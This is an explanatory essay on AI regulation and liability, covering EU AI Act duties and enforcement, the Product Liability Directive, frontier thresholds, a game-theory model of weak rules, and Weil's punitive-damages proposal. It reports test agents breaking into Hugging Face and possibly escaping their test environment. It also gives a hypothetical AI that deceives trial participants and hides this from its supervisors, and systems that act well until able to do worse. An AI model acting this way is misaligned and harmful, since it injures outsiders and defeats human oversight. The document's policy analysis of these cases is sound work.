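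Which side is right depends partly on how long checks on frontier models can delay the spread of dangerous capabilities. The UK institute cited estimates in 2025 that open models trailed the best closed ones by four to eight months. Six months would give software companies time to fix many of the flaws a new model could exploit, provided they had access to the model first, but it would usually be too short to develop and distribute a vaccine. Rules on frontier developers may protect better against hacking than against engineered diseases, and even that protection depends on foreign developers not reaching the same capability first.

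### No known incident on the statutory scale

No AI incident is publicly known to have killed or seriously injured more than 50 people, or to have caused more than $1 billion in property damage, in any of the ways these laws list. On the published evidence, the Hugging Face breach was far below that scale. But the public record is incomplete. OpenAI did not report the RubyGems attack to the European Union's AI Office, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. An event that killed more than 50 people would be hard to hide, but investigators might not realise that an AI model had contributed.

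A short record without catastrophes is also weak evidence about rare events. Even if a catastrophe had a 10 percent chance of happening each year, there would be a 73 percent chance of three years passing without one. Legislators therefore have no history of losses from which to estimate how much safety is worth paying for. Aviation regulators, who also have few crashes to study, collect reports of near misses. California will start publishing yearly summaries of AI incidents in 2027, but SB 53's definition of an incident excludes most near misses. Apart from certain cases of deception, it covers only events in which someone was hurt or a catastrophe happened.

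## The European Union's separate duties for models and uses

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 regulates both companies that train frontier models, as California does, and companies that use AI for important decisions, as Colorado does. The Act leaves compensation to other laws, which help an injured consumer far more than they help a company whose computers an AI agent has broken into.

### Models with systemic risk

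The act's first track covers general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of tasks and which other firms can build into their products. Every company that develops such a model and puts it on the EU market, called a provider, must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers have heavier duties if the model poses "systemic risk", roughly the risk of large-scale harm across the EU.

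The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The provider must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks, and may argue that its model is less dangerous than its size suggests. The Commission can also designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk because of its capabilities or its number of users. The presumption would not have covered DeepSeek's R1, but the Commission could have designated it. California officials can only recommend that legislators change the state's threshold.

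The provider of a model with systemic risk must evaluate it, including by having testers attack it. The provider must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the computers that hold it. A code of practice published in 2025 gives more detailed guidance. OpenAI and Anthropic signed it and Meta refused, but a company that doesn't sign must show that it complies in some other way. Under SB 53 a developer can comply by keeping weak promises, whereas the AI Act requires the provider to actually reduce the risk, so the Commission could find a safety plan inadequate even if the company had followed it.

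The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If the hypothetical developer that refused to spend $200 million on a precaution had annual revenue of $30 billion, its maximum fine would be $900 million. The precaution would be worth taking if the company put its chance of receiving the maximum fine above about 22 percent. An order to withdraw a model could cost more than the fine. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam expects corrective orders to outnumber major fines in the first year (Help Net Security, 2026, *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU*).

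### High-risk uses and everything else

The second track applies regardless of computing power. A system is high-risk if its purpose is on a list that includes recruitment, credit scoring, life and health insurance, education, critical infrastructure, law enforcement and migration. It is also high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as medical devices, toys and lifts, or is itself such a product. The provider of a high-risk system must manage risks, check the quality of its data, build in logs and human oversight, and confirm that the system meets the act's requirements before selling it. Deployers must follow the instructions, assign competent people to supervise the system and watch for problems. Before using the system, some deployers, including public bodies and lenders, must assess its effect on people's fundamental rights.

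None of these duties applies yet. A set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 27, 2026, moved the start to December 2, 2027 for the listed purposes and August 2, 2028 for regulated products. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), legislators said they delayed the duties because technical standards were late and member states were slow to set up their authorities. A system already on the market when the duties start is exempt until someone significantly changes its design, and that test applies to each type and model. A vendor that released a hiring program in November 2027 could apparently keep selling the same version to private employers for years. Systems meant for public authorities must eventually comply even if nobody changes them.

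Most other uses carry light duties or none. Companies must tell people when a chatbot is talking to them, disclose deepfakes and mark synthetic content so that software can recognise it. Uses such as spam filters carry none of these duties. The act also bans a few practices, such as social scoring and, since December 2, 2026, apps that make sexual images of people without their consent.

For now, the EU therefore has roughly the arrangement that supporters of separate frontier rules want. The most capable models have their own rules, while a rejected job applicant relies on discrimination and data-protection law. This arrangement exists because the EU delayed the high-risk duties, and it should last only until they begin.

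### Which incidents a company must report

The EU AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The limit for high-risk systems is 15 days, according to Springlex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* (2024). The code of practice adds deadlines for models, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI found the administrator-level break-in on its own network on July 5, so a five-day deadline counted from then would have fallen on July 10, the day before its agents entered Hugging Face.

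But OpenAI could have argued that nothing reportable had happened by then. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) quotes the act's definition of a serious incident, which covers an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of these results:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
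- serious harm to property or the environment

Each of these is harm that has already occurred, so on an ordinary reading the definition leaves out near misses. DLA Piper adds that the act defines many of the terms vaguely or not at all. For example, it is unclear whether copying a company's private code is "serious harm to property".

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) suggests that the act may not have required this, while *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) considers the breach reportable but warns that future incidents may not be. OpenAI filed no formal report about RubyGems, or about a German-language website that its agents had used as a message board. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* infers that the company may be reading the duty narrowly.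 OpenAI has said that its agents used RubyGems for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and that it could not confirm researchers' claims of an attempt to exploit a security flaw. If OpenAI is right about the facts, such a reading is defensible. But OpenAI made that judgment itself, and officials could not review it until independent researchers exposed the case.

There is also a dispute over whether the act applied to these tests. It exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Lawyers argue that the exemption puts the tests outside the AI Office's authority, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). But a Commission official said the act can apply if a model breaks out of its test environment and affects the EU market, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von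 OpenAI und Anthropic*.

The wording partly supports each side. "Real-world testing" normally means a planned trial, which hardly describes an accidental escape. But providers of models with systemic risk must address risks from a model's development as well as its use. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part in the July tests, and if it was already on the EU market, the exemption would be harder to apply to its small share of the activity. If the lawyers are right, the EU's model rules would not cover most of the conduct that hurt Hugging Face, whereas SB 53 explicitly covers a developer's internal use of its models.

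### Enforcement up to December 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their breaches before telling the public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. On August 24 the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models, with extra questions for those whose models pose systemic risk (Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The questions to the most advanced developers covered security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models.

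*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that on November 6 the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, asking how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, what the companies had since changed, and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the companies had reported incidents but the reports gave her no overall picture. She added in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. She said formal investigations were possible. The Commission does not appear to have announced any finding of a breach, or any fine, by early December.

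The AI Office will need technical staff to check the answers. Its evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Uuk describes an open letter in which several non-profits, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urge the EU to build up its capacity to verify what providers say. They are concerned that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations, for example about how much computing power they used.

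### Why the act pays no damages

The AI Act follows the pattern of EU product safety law, in which authorities inspect products and punish companies, while injured people seek compensation under other laws. Fines under the act go to public funds, and the act leaves existing rights to compensation unchanged. The Commission proposed the act in 2021. In 2022 it made two proposals on liability, one for defective products and one for fault, but only the first became law.

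A victim may have no formal way to complain. Help Net Security explains that the AI Office's public complaints tool does not cover the duties on general-purpose models. Downstream providers, which build systems on another developer's model, have their own channel, and insiders can report anonymously. A company hacked by a model could therefore use the downstream channel only if it also built products on models from the same developer, though it could still write to the AI Office.

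People have more power to act against the banned practices, since the Commission says they can enforce these bans directly in court, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). National law determines whether a successful claimant also receives money. In Germany, anyone who breaks a law intended to protect particular people must compensate them for the resulting harm, but courts have not yet settled which of the act's duties qualify as such laws.

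### The revised Product Liability Directive

Since 1985, EU law has made manufacturers liable for injuries from defective products without proof of carelessness, but it left doubt about whether software was a product. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) makes clear that it is. The directive applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, and member states must write it into their own law. The 1985 rules still cover older products, including a model released in September 2026, unless its maker later modifies it so substantially that it counts as a new product.

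The directive treats software as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, but does not treat information as one. A reader therefore cannot use the directive to sue over the contents of an e-book. Judge Conway drew a similar distinction between Character.AI's app and the ideas its chatbots expressed. European courts may also find it hard to decide whether a chatbot's bad advice is a software defect or just information.

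The injured person can sue the manufacturers of the product and of any defective component, and each is liable for the full amount. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the injured person can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. A shop is liable only if it fails to identify one of these companies, or its own supplier, within a month. A frontier developer whose model runs inside another company's device could probably be sued as a component manufacturer. The injured person would not need to show the close involvement that Garcia alleged against Google. The developer could avoid liability by proving that the defect came from the device's design or the device maker's instructions.

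Claimants can prove their cases more easily than under the 1985 rules. Once a claimant has presented a plausible case, the court must order the company to disclose relevant evidence, but only what is necessary and with protection for trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned. If the product was defective and the harm is typical of that defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the harm.

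If the technology is so complex that proof remains excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant has to show only that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. She need not explain how the AI works. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions. A breach of the AI Act's high-risk duties could also create a presumption of defect, but those duties have been postponed. Until they apply, claimants must point to breaches of other safety rules.

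The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. Discrimination, invasion of privacy and purely financial loss do not support a claim on their own, so the rejected job applicant has no claim under it. Companies cannot limit their liability by contract, and member states cannot cap it. If the liable company is insolvent, a member state may set up a compensation scheme, preferably without public money.

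A manufacturer can still avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available at the time. Frontier developers may try this defence when a model has an unexpected capability. But the directive's introductory text states that a manufacturer remains liable if it designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour. Member states may also remove the defence for particular kinds of products.

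Free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity is exempt. If a company builds such software into its product and the software injures someone, the company is liable, not the volunteer who wrote it. A university group that publishes a model's weights would usually be exempt. Charging a price makes the supply commercial, and so does collecting personal data for most purposes. The directive is less clear about some other business motives, such as when a large company gives weights away to attract customers.

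### An injury from an AI insulin pump

Suppose a woman with diabetes buys an AI-controlled insulin pump for €4,000 in 2027. After a software update, it gives her too much insulin while she is driving. She crashes her €9,000 car, breaks a leg, and loses €40,000 in wages and medical costs. The directive entitles her to €49,000, plus money for pain and suffering if her country's law allows it. It does not cover the price of the pump, which she would have to seek from the seller under consumer law. If she had been driving a van used only for her business, she could not recover the van's value either.

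Her lawyer would ask for the pump's dosing records. A court could treat ten times the normal dose as an obvious malfunction, but if the dose looked reasonable and was wrong for her, she might need the rule on excessive difficulty. The manufacturer could not argue that the defect arose after the sale, because it supplied the update. The AI Act's duties for medical devices will not apply until August 2028, but medical-device law already sets mandatory safety rules, and breaching those could also create a presumption.

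If her car hit a pedestrian, he could sue the pump's manufacturer on the same terms, even though he had never bought or used a pump. The directive therefore protects third parties, as long as they are people and have suffered a kind of harm it covers.

### A break-in by a model under test

Suppose agents that an American developer is testing break into a European software company and copy its code. The company spends €2 million investigating the intrusion and rebuilding its servers. It cannot recover that money under the directive, because only natural persons can claim. Even a self-employed programmer's claim for the same kind of loss would fail, since the directive excludes property used exclusively for work, data used for work and purely financial losses.

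The developer would also have the defence that it had never put the model on the market or into service in the EU. If the agents had deleted family photographs belonging to a private customer of the software company, this defence could defeat the customer's claim, even though the directive covers that type of loss.

The software company would have to rely on national fault law, which the directive leaves intact. It would need to prove that the developer was careless and that this led to the break-in, and show that national law compensates its kind of loss. French law in principle covers any loss caused by a person's fault, including financial loss. German negligence law protects listed interests, such as health and property, and generally excludes purely financial loss. Deleted files might count as property damage in Germany, but lost sales probably would not. EU rules usually apply the law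 of the country where the damage occurs, so the same attack could have different results for servers in Paris and in Frankfurt.

The Commission's other 2022 proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier for companies as well as individuals to pursue fault claims. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. In some cases, they could also have presumed that a defendant's fault had caused what an AI system did. The Commission expected no agreement on the proposal, so it announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw it, and did so later that year.

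The withdrawn directive might not have helped the software company much. Its disclosure rule would not have applied, because an agent taking a hacking test is not a high-risk system. Even with the presumption, the company would have had to prove that the developer was at fault, which is probably the hardest part of the claim. It would need to know what the developer's staff had noticed and when, and courts in many EU countries give claimants less access to an opponent's documents than American courts do. OpenAI published an account of its missed warnings, but another developer might publish nothing. The AI Office might hold the relevant documents, but the AI Act requires the office to protect confidential business information.

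## Where the line between developer and deployer falls

Separate rules for frontier development have to specify which companies they bind. Legislators have mostly used training compute, sometimes combined with training cost or revenue. Other proposals are based on a company's research spending or its models' capabilities.

### Five tests applied to OpenAI

In January 2025, OpenAI released o3-mini, a small model that works through a problem before it answers. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that it matched the company's full-size o1 in mathematics and coding. They think its training probably used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, which is California's threshold. The five tests give different answers:

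| Test | Threshold | OpenAI and o3-mini in early 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 10²⁶ operations in California, 10²⁵ in the EU | Probably misses o3-mini at 10²⁶; outsiders cannot tell at 10²⁵ |
| Training cost | $100 million in SB 1047, alongside compute | Probably misses o3-mini |
| Revenue | $500 million a year in California, alongside compute | Covers OpenAI |
| Research spending | $1 billion a year in Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample text | Covers OpenAI |
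| Measured capability | For illustration, "High" on OpenAI's own risk scale | Misses o3-mini, which OpenAI rated "Medium" |

A threshold based on revenue or research spending applies to the whole company, so it covers OpenAI whatever it builds. One based on a model's compute, cost or capability can cover OpenAI's largest model but miss a small one that is nearly as good. California combines the two approaches, but most of its duties concern models above the compute threshold, so a large developer can have those duties for one product and not for another.

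Under a compute threshold, a developer knows before training starts whether the law will apply, because it plans the size of the run in advance. A capability threshold lacks this advantage because nobody can measure a model's capabilities until training is well under way. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that if a developer's duties begin only when it finds a dangerous capability, it has a reason not to look for one. Legislators could avoid this by using another test to decide which developers must evaluate their models, then using the results to decide which safeguards each model needs.

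A revenue test misses a developer funded by investors rather than sales. Safe Superintelligence, a laboratory founded in 2024, raised $1 billion within months, before it had anything to sell. A research-spending test would cover such a company once its spending reached the rate that frontier work requires.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan want frontier rules to apply to companies. Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion in the previous calendar year on developing AI models with a broad range of abilities, or who plans to spend that much in the current year. Ramakrishnan is a law professor at Yale, and Ball joined the White House science office after co-writing the paper.

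Some argue that training compute is becoming a worse guide to what a model can do. Models such as o1 perform better when they get more computing time for each question, which a threshold based on training compute doesn't count. It is also unclear what counts as training. A developer may use one model to write practice material for another, restart a failed run from an earlier point, or let a model keep learning after release. If two states counted these steps differently, the same model could legally be a frontier model in one state and not in the other.

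Some risks don't come from any single model. A developer might own a capable agent that lacks knowledge of how to make pathogens and a weaker model that has it, and connecting the two would create the danger. A spy might steal a training method, or an employee might sabotage the monitoring system. The Hugging Face breach fits this argument well, because OpenAI's handling of credentials and alarms mattered as much as the model did. A spending test would have covered OpenAI's conduct without requiring anyone to establish how it had trained the unreleased model.

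Company-based rules also avoid the question of when a modified model becomes a new one. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a developer could regularly report new capabilities in any of its models, along with major decisions likely to bring a large gain in capability or a serious new risk. They compare AI developers to banks, where a failure in the firm's procedures can make a safe product dangerous overnight. Regulating products one at a time makes more sense for drugs, because a drug that has left the factory rarely becomes riskier through something its manufacturer does later.

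Ball and Ramakrishnan are also sceptical of rules on uses. In 2025, Texas legislators considered a bill, HB 1709, that would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI systems that affect decisions about jobs, loans and other services. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that an employer who advertised a job on social media might have needed both, because an algorithm decides who sees the post. Leicht, in *AI Is Not A Product*, prefers rules on companies and other inputs, partly because product rules miss models that a developer runs only internally. He accepts that this would leave some preventable harm, including scams. A scam victim would then depend on general technology law, which may not help her if the scammer has disappeared.

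A company could try to escape a spending test by spreading its research among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and bank regulators already know how to treat companies under common control as one, and that the trick would be obvious in an industry with so few frontier developers. It may be harder to decide what counts as AI research. The same chips can train models and serve customers, and the same engineers may work on both, so a company near $1 billion could easily dispute which of its costs count. Still, accountants have much more experience with disputes about spending than about training operations.

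The test also misses smaller companies that do dangerous work with adapted open models. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that they have no very good answer for risky systems behind the frontier. They also don't choose the duties for covered companies, which could range from publishing information to undergoing inspections like those at nuclear plants. A law could therefore follow their proposal and cover the right companies, but require almost nothing of them.

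### Firms that modify another company's model

Tests aimed at the original developer may not cover those who modify its model afterwards. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, estimate that there are thousands of these modifiers, from individuals to multinational companies. The number of organisations using Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which lets customers modify models, grew from more than 1,000 to more than 18,000 during 2023.

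A downstream developer can raise the risk by removing a model's safeguards or by making the model more capable, and may do so by accident. Researchers have found that fine-tuning on common, harmless data can weaken safeguards. The original developer cannot foresee every change its customers might make. A customer that fine-tunes through an API may not notice the damage, because it cannot inspect the weights and knows little about how the developer trained them.

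Under the AI Act, someone can turn an existing general-purpose model into a new one, but the act does not specify how much change that takes. Under an indicative test in the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a firm becomes the provider of a new model if its modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the original posed systemic risk, the modifier also takes on the heavier duties. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold for a model with systemic risk is a third of 10²⁵ operations. Williams and colleagues report that the EU's AI Office expects very few downstream developers to be covered.

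Suppose a developer trained a model with 6 × 10²⁵ operations. A modifier would become a provider if it used more than 2 × 10²⁵ operations. But fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 percent of the compute used in the original training, which here is less than 6 × 10²³ operations, or about a thirty-third of the threshold. Williams and colleagues cite research on improvements made after training, most of which raised scores on particular tests by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. A modifier could therefore improve a model's performance on some tasks as much as training it with 3 × 10²⁶ operations would, and still be far below the threshold. It could also improve the model with scaffolding, software that lets a model use tools or work in several steps, which may require no training.

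The Commission's rule therefore keeps ordinary businesses out of the frontier regime, but it measures the modifier's effort rather than the resulting danger. A test based on danger would require each modifier to judge whether it had made the model unacceptably risky, and many lack the expertise. Williams and colleagues would regulate downstream developers only if their changes made the risk unacceptable and regulating them would meaningfully reduce it.

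For now, they recommend voluntary guidance for everyone and rules that make the original developer guard against risky modifications. A developer that offers fine-tuning through an API could, for example, refuse certain changes. They warn that it might refuse too many, including changes that a cybersecurity firm wants for a better defensive tool. They also found verified cases of harm from modified models "surprisingly scarce", partly because it is difficult to prove that a modification caused the harm. This scarcity favours waiting before putting duties on thousands of firms, as long as someone is collecting the evidence.

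### How long a frontier-only rule covers a capability

Once the original developer publishes a model's weights, it can do little about modifications. The UK AI Security Institute estimates that open models lag the best closed models by four to eight months, which is roughly how long a frontier-only rule can control a new capability. If a closed model could first break into well-defended networks in January, an open model might match it between May and September. The rule would still cover newer and stronger models after that, but anyone with enough computing power could use the January capability without safeguards.

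The lag is an average across many tasks, and a particular skill could spread faster or slower. Some open models also come from companies large enough for a frontier law to cover, and those companies would have to meet the law's duties before publishing the weights. That protection is weaker when the company is abroad. The Chinese company Moonshot AI published the full weights of its Kimi K3 model in 2026, according to Fast Company's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*. California would struggle to enforce a safety framework against a developer with no staff or assets in the United States.

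As training methods improve, developers can also reach a given capability with less compute, so a fixed threshold eventually stops covering it. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a capability that first required 5 × 10²⁶ operations would need fewer than 10²⁶ after about 19 months, and a new developer could reach it without coming under California's law. To keep covering a capability that once needed 10²⁶ operations, legislators would have to lower the threshold to about 3 × 10²⁴ after 40 months, roughly the compute used to train DeepSeek's R1. A threshold that low would cover many models that are far from the frontier.

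A test based on research spending has the same limit, because a company that copies an old capability cheaply never spends $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan think that if very dangerous capabilities spread this way, governments might consider restricting who can possess powerful models, though this would seriously reduce personal liberty and might not work unless other countries cooperated. They are more confident about making critical infrastructure harder to attack, partly by giving its defenders the newest models.

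### How a weak rule can lower safety

Even when the line between developer and deployer is clear, a duty on one can change what the other does. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari study this in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) using game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose. Yildirim reports in *Weak AI Regulation Is Worse Than No Regulation, Researchers Claim* (2026) that the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the work on July 20, 2026.

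The game has a regulator, a developer that builds a general-purpose model, and an application firm that adapts it for one market. The regulator moves first and sets a minimum level of safety for the developer, the application firm or both. The two companies then agree how to split the revenue. The developer builds the model to some level of safety, and the application firm decides how much more safety to add before selling the product. Either company can walk away, in which case both earn nothing. In the full game the companies also choose how well the product performs, but the main result appears even when safety is the only choice.

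Let *a* be the level of safety the developer reaches and *b* the level of the finished product. In the simplest numerical example, each unit of safety brings in one unit of revenue, and the cost of safety rises with the square of the amount a company adds. If the developer's share of the revenue is *s*, the profits are:

developer: *s* · *b* − *a*²

application firm: (1 − *s*) · *b* − (*b* − *a*)²

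If the two companies split revenue equally and no rule applies, the application firm adds safety until the cost of adding more exceeds its half of the extra revenue. It stops at 0.25. The developer faces the same trade-off and also contributes 0.25, so the product's total safety is 0.50 and each company earns about 0.188.

Now suppose the regulator requires a safety level of 0.49 and makes only the application firm responsible for meeting it. If the developer contributes nothing, the application firm would prefer to stop at 0.25, but the law requires it to reach 0.49. That costs it 0.240, and its half of the revenue is 0.245, so it makes a tiny profit and stays in business. The developer also receives 0.245 without spending anything. Since that is more than the 0.188 it earned before, it stops investing in safety. The product ends at 0.49, slightly less safe than with no rule.

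The loss can be larger. With these numbers, a floor below 0.375 changes nothing, because the developer earns more by carrying on as before. Any floor between 0.375 and 0.50 lowers safety to that floor, so a floor just above 0.375 reduces safety by almost a quarter.

The same formulas give these results for other rules, with the split fixed at half each:

| Minimum safety level | Developer adds | Application firm adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Application firm's profit |
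|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.49 for the application firm | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 1.00 for the application firm | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
| 0.50 for the developer | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| 0.50 for the developer, 1.00 for the application firm | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

When the regulator binds both companies, safety doubles and both earn more than they did without a rule. A promise between them would not achieve this, because the application firm would gain by breaking it. Once the developer had contributed 0.50 to safety, the application firm would earn 0.313 by contributing only 0.25, leaving the developer with 0.125. The developer expects this, so it never makes the larger investment. A legal duty holds both companies to the larger investment, and Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may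 be why some companies ask for regulation.

Yildirim's headline goes further than this result supports. A strict rule for the application firm alone also brings safety to 1.00 in this example, because the developer has to contribute something to keep its partner in business. But the application firm then earns nothing, and a real company would probably leave the market. Since a strict enough rule on one company can produce the same safety, the best argument for binding both is that they share the cost.

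Laufer and colleagues also let the companies renegotiate the split after the regulator announces the rule. If they choose the split that maximises their combined profit under the 0.49 floor, the developer takes about 88 percent of the revenue. Each company adds 0.245 to safety, so the total still falls to 0.49, but the developer now gains mainly from its large share of the revenue. For the game in which the companies choose only safety, they prove that for every split that gives both companies a share, some weak floor on the application firm lowers safety. The range of harmful floors is narrower when the application firm keeps more of the revenue. They then simulated 49,686 versions of the game in which the companies also chose performance, and again found that floors just below the unregulated level could backfire.

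### From the game to actual laws

Writing in Fast Company, Laufer explains that the model isolates how one company responds when the law limits another's choices, and does not measure any existing law or show whether policymakers should use liability, audits or taxes. A "weak" rule is one that demands no more safety than the companies would have provided anyway. Regulators rarely know how much safety that is, so they could set a harmful minimum without realising it.

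Laufer's example is a company that adapts a general-purpose model to summarise doctors' notes. It can check the summaries and have people review them, but cannot easily find flaws inherited from the developer. In the game, the application firm can make up for anything the developer leaves out. If the medical company could not do that, it could not meet the standard alone, and a developer that wanted its share of the revenue would have to keep investing. Competition could have a similar effect, because the medical company might switch to a rival's safer model. The basic game has only one developer, so the standard may be less likely to backfire in markets where customers can choose among several.

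Another assumption in the game is that a safer product earns more. This is reasonable for medical summaries, since a hospital will pay for accuracy, but less so for catastrophic risks to third parties, which a hospital has little reason to pay to reduce. If safety brought in no revenue, neither company would invest in it without a rule, and a weak rule on the application firm could not make matters worse. But a duty on both companies would then cost them money instead of raising their profits, and legislators would have to justify it by the harm it prevented to outsiders.

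## Weil's proposal for strict liability and punitive damages

Weil wants courts to make developers pay for the catastrophic risks they impose on outsiders before any catastrophe happens. Frontier developers would be strictly liable for the harm their models cause. When a small accident showed that a developer had risked a much larger one, the court would add punitive damages. Developers would also have to carry liability insurance, with more coverage for models that have more dangerous capabilities.

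### Dynamite, tigers and frontier models

In *Your AI Breaks It?* (2024), Weil proposes extending the US rule of strict liability for "abnormally dangerous" activities to the development of frontier models. Under this rule, someone blasting with dynamite who hits a passer-by with rubble must pay, however careful he was, and so must the owner of a pet tiger that bites a neighbour. Weil thinks negligence is too narrow. After a car crash, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the risk to other people. Similarly, he argues, a developer that ran all the customary tests would probably escape liability, even if its engineers knew that the safeguards were unlikely to hold.

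The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of US case law, sets two conditions for an abnormally dangerous activity. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage. Weil considers frontier training clearly uncommon because it needs so much computing power, which leaves the first condition as the main question. The second condition may be harder to meet than he allows, because the Restatement's commentary treats power lines as common even though a single company may run them, and millions of people use frontier models.

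A legislature could avoid both questions by passing a statute, but it would have to decide which losses count. The existing rule covers injury and property damage, so it would compensate Hugging Face for little of what it lost, which was mainly staff time and security.

### Charging for a disaster that did not happen

Strict liability alone does not solve the problem of the judgment-proof developer, which could not pay the damages for a catastrophe. Weil would therefore have courts award punitive damages before a catastrophe happens, for accidents small enough that the developer can pay.

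Weil imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough participants honestly, so it deceives and pressures people into joining and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. The jury finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk was $2 billion. Divided among the hundred participants, this would give each $20 million in punitive damages, on top of $100,000 for the harm they suffered.

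Under those figures, the developer pays for the whole risk only if an accident like this one was certain to happen. If its chance was one in ten, the developer's expected payment was only $200 million for a $2 billion risk. To charge the full amount, the court would have to divide the expected cost of the catastrophe by the probability of the accident, which gives $20 billion. In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil described the general idea to the podcast host Filan as spreading the expected harm across the cases in which a developer can pay.

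### A $10 billion award for a $100 million accident

Suppose a system has a 1-in-100 chance of causing a $100 million accident and a 1-in-100,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster. According to Filan, US agencies value a life at $10 million, so $10 trillion is the cost of a million deaths. The accident has an expected cost of $1 million and the disaster one of $100 million. Nobody could pay for the disaster, so the court has to recover its expected cost from the accident cases. It divides $100 million by the 1-in-100 chance of an accident and adds the result, $10 billion, to the $100 million in ordinary damages as a punitive award. The developer then expects to pay 1 percent of $10.1 billion, or $101 million, which equals the harm it expects to cause.

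If the developer spent $30 million on a precaution that halved both risks, society would save $50.5 million. The table shows what the developer would save, excluding the effect of its own ruin in the disaster, which adds at most $500,000 to its expected losses.

| Situation | Paid after an accident | Expected payment without the precaution | Saving from the precaution | Worth $30 million? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
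| Ordinary damages only | $100 million | $1 million | $0.5 million | No |
| $10 billion award, developer has $50 billion | $10.1 billion | $101 million | $50.5 million | Yes |
| $10 billion award, developer has $2 billion | $2 billion | $20 million | $10 million | No |
| Accidents have a 1-in-10,000 chance, developer has $50 billion | $50 billion | $5 million | $2.5 million | No |

In the last row, accidents are a hundred times rarer, so the award would have to be $1 trillion, and even a rich developer could pay only a twentieth of it. If the system never caused a small accident, the developer would pay nothing. This could happen with the kind of system Weil worries about, which behaves well until it gets the opportunity to do something far worse.

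Weil's rule of thumb is that with 1,000 warning accidents for every disaster, punitive damages can deal with harm up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss. He told Filan that insurance policies topped out at about $10 billion, which would put the limit at $10 trillion. The example has the same ratio of accidents to disasters, so it is already at the limit of what the scheme could handle. With ten warning accidents per disaster, the limit would fall to $100 billion.

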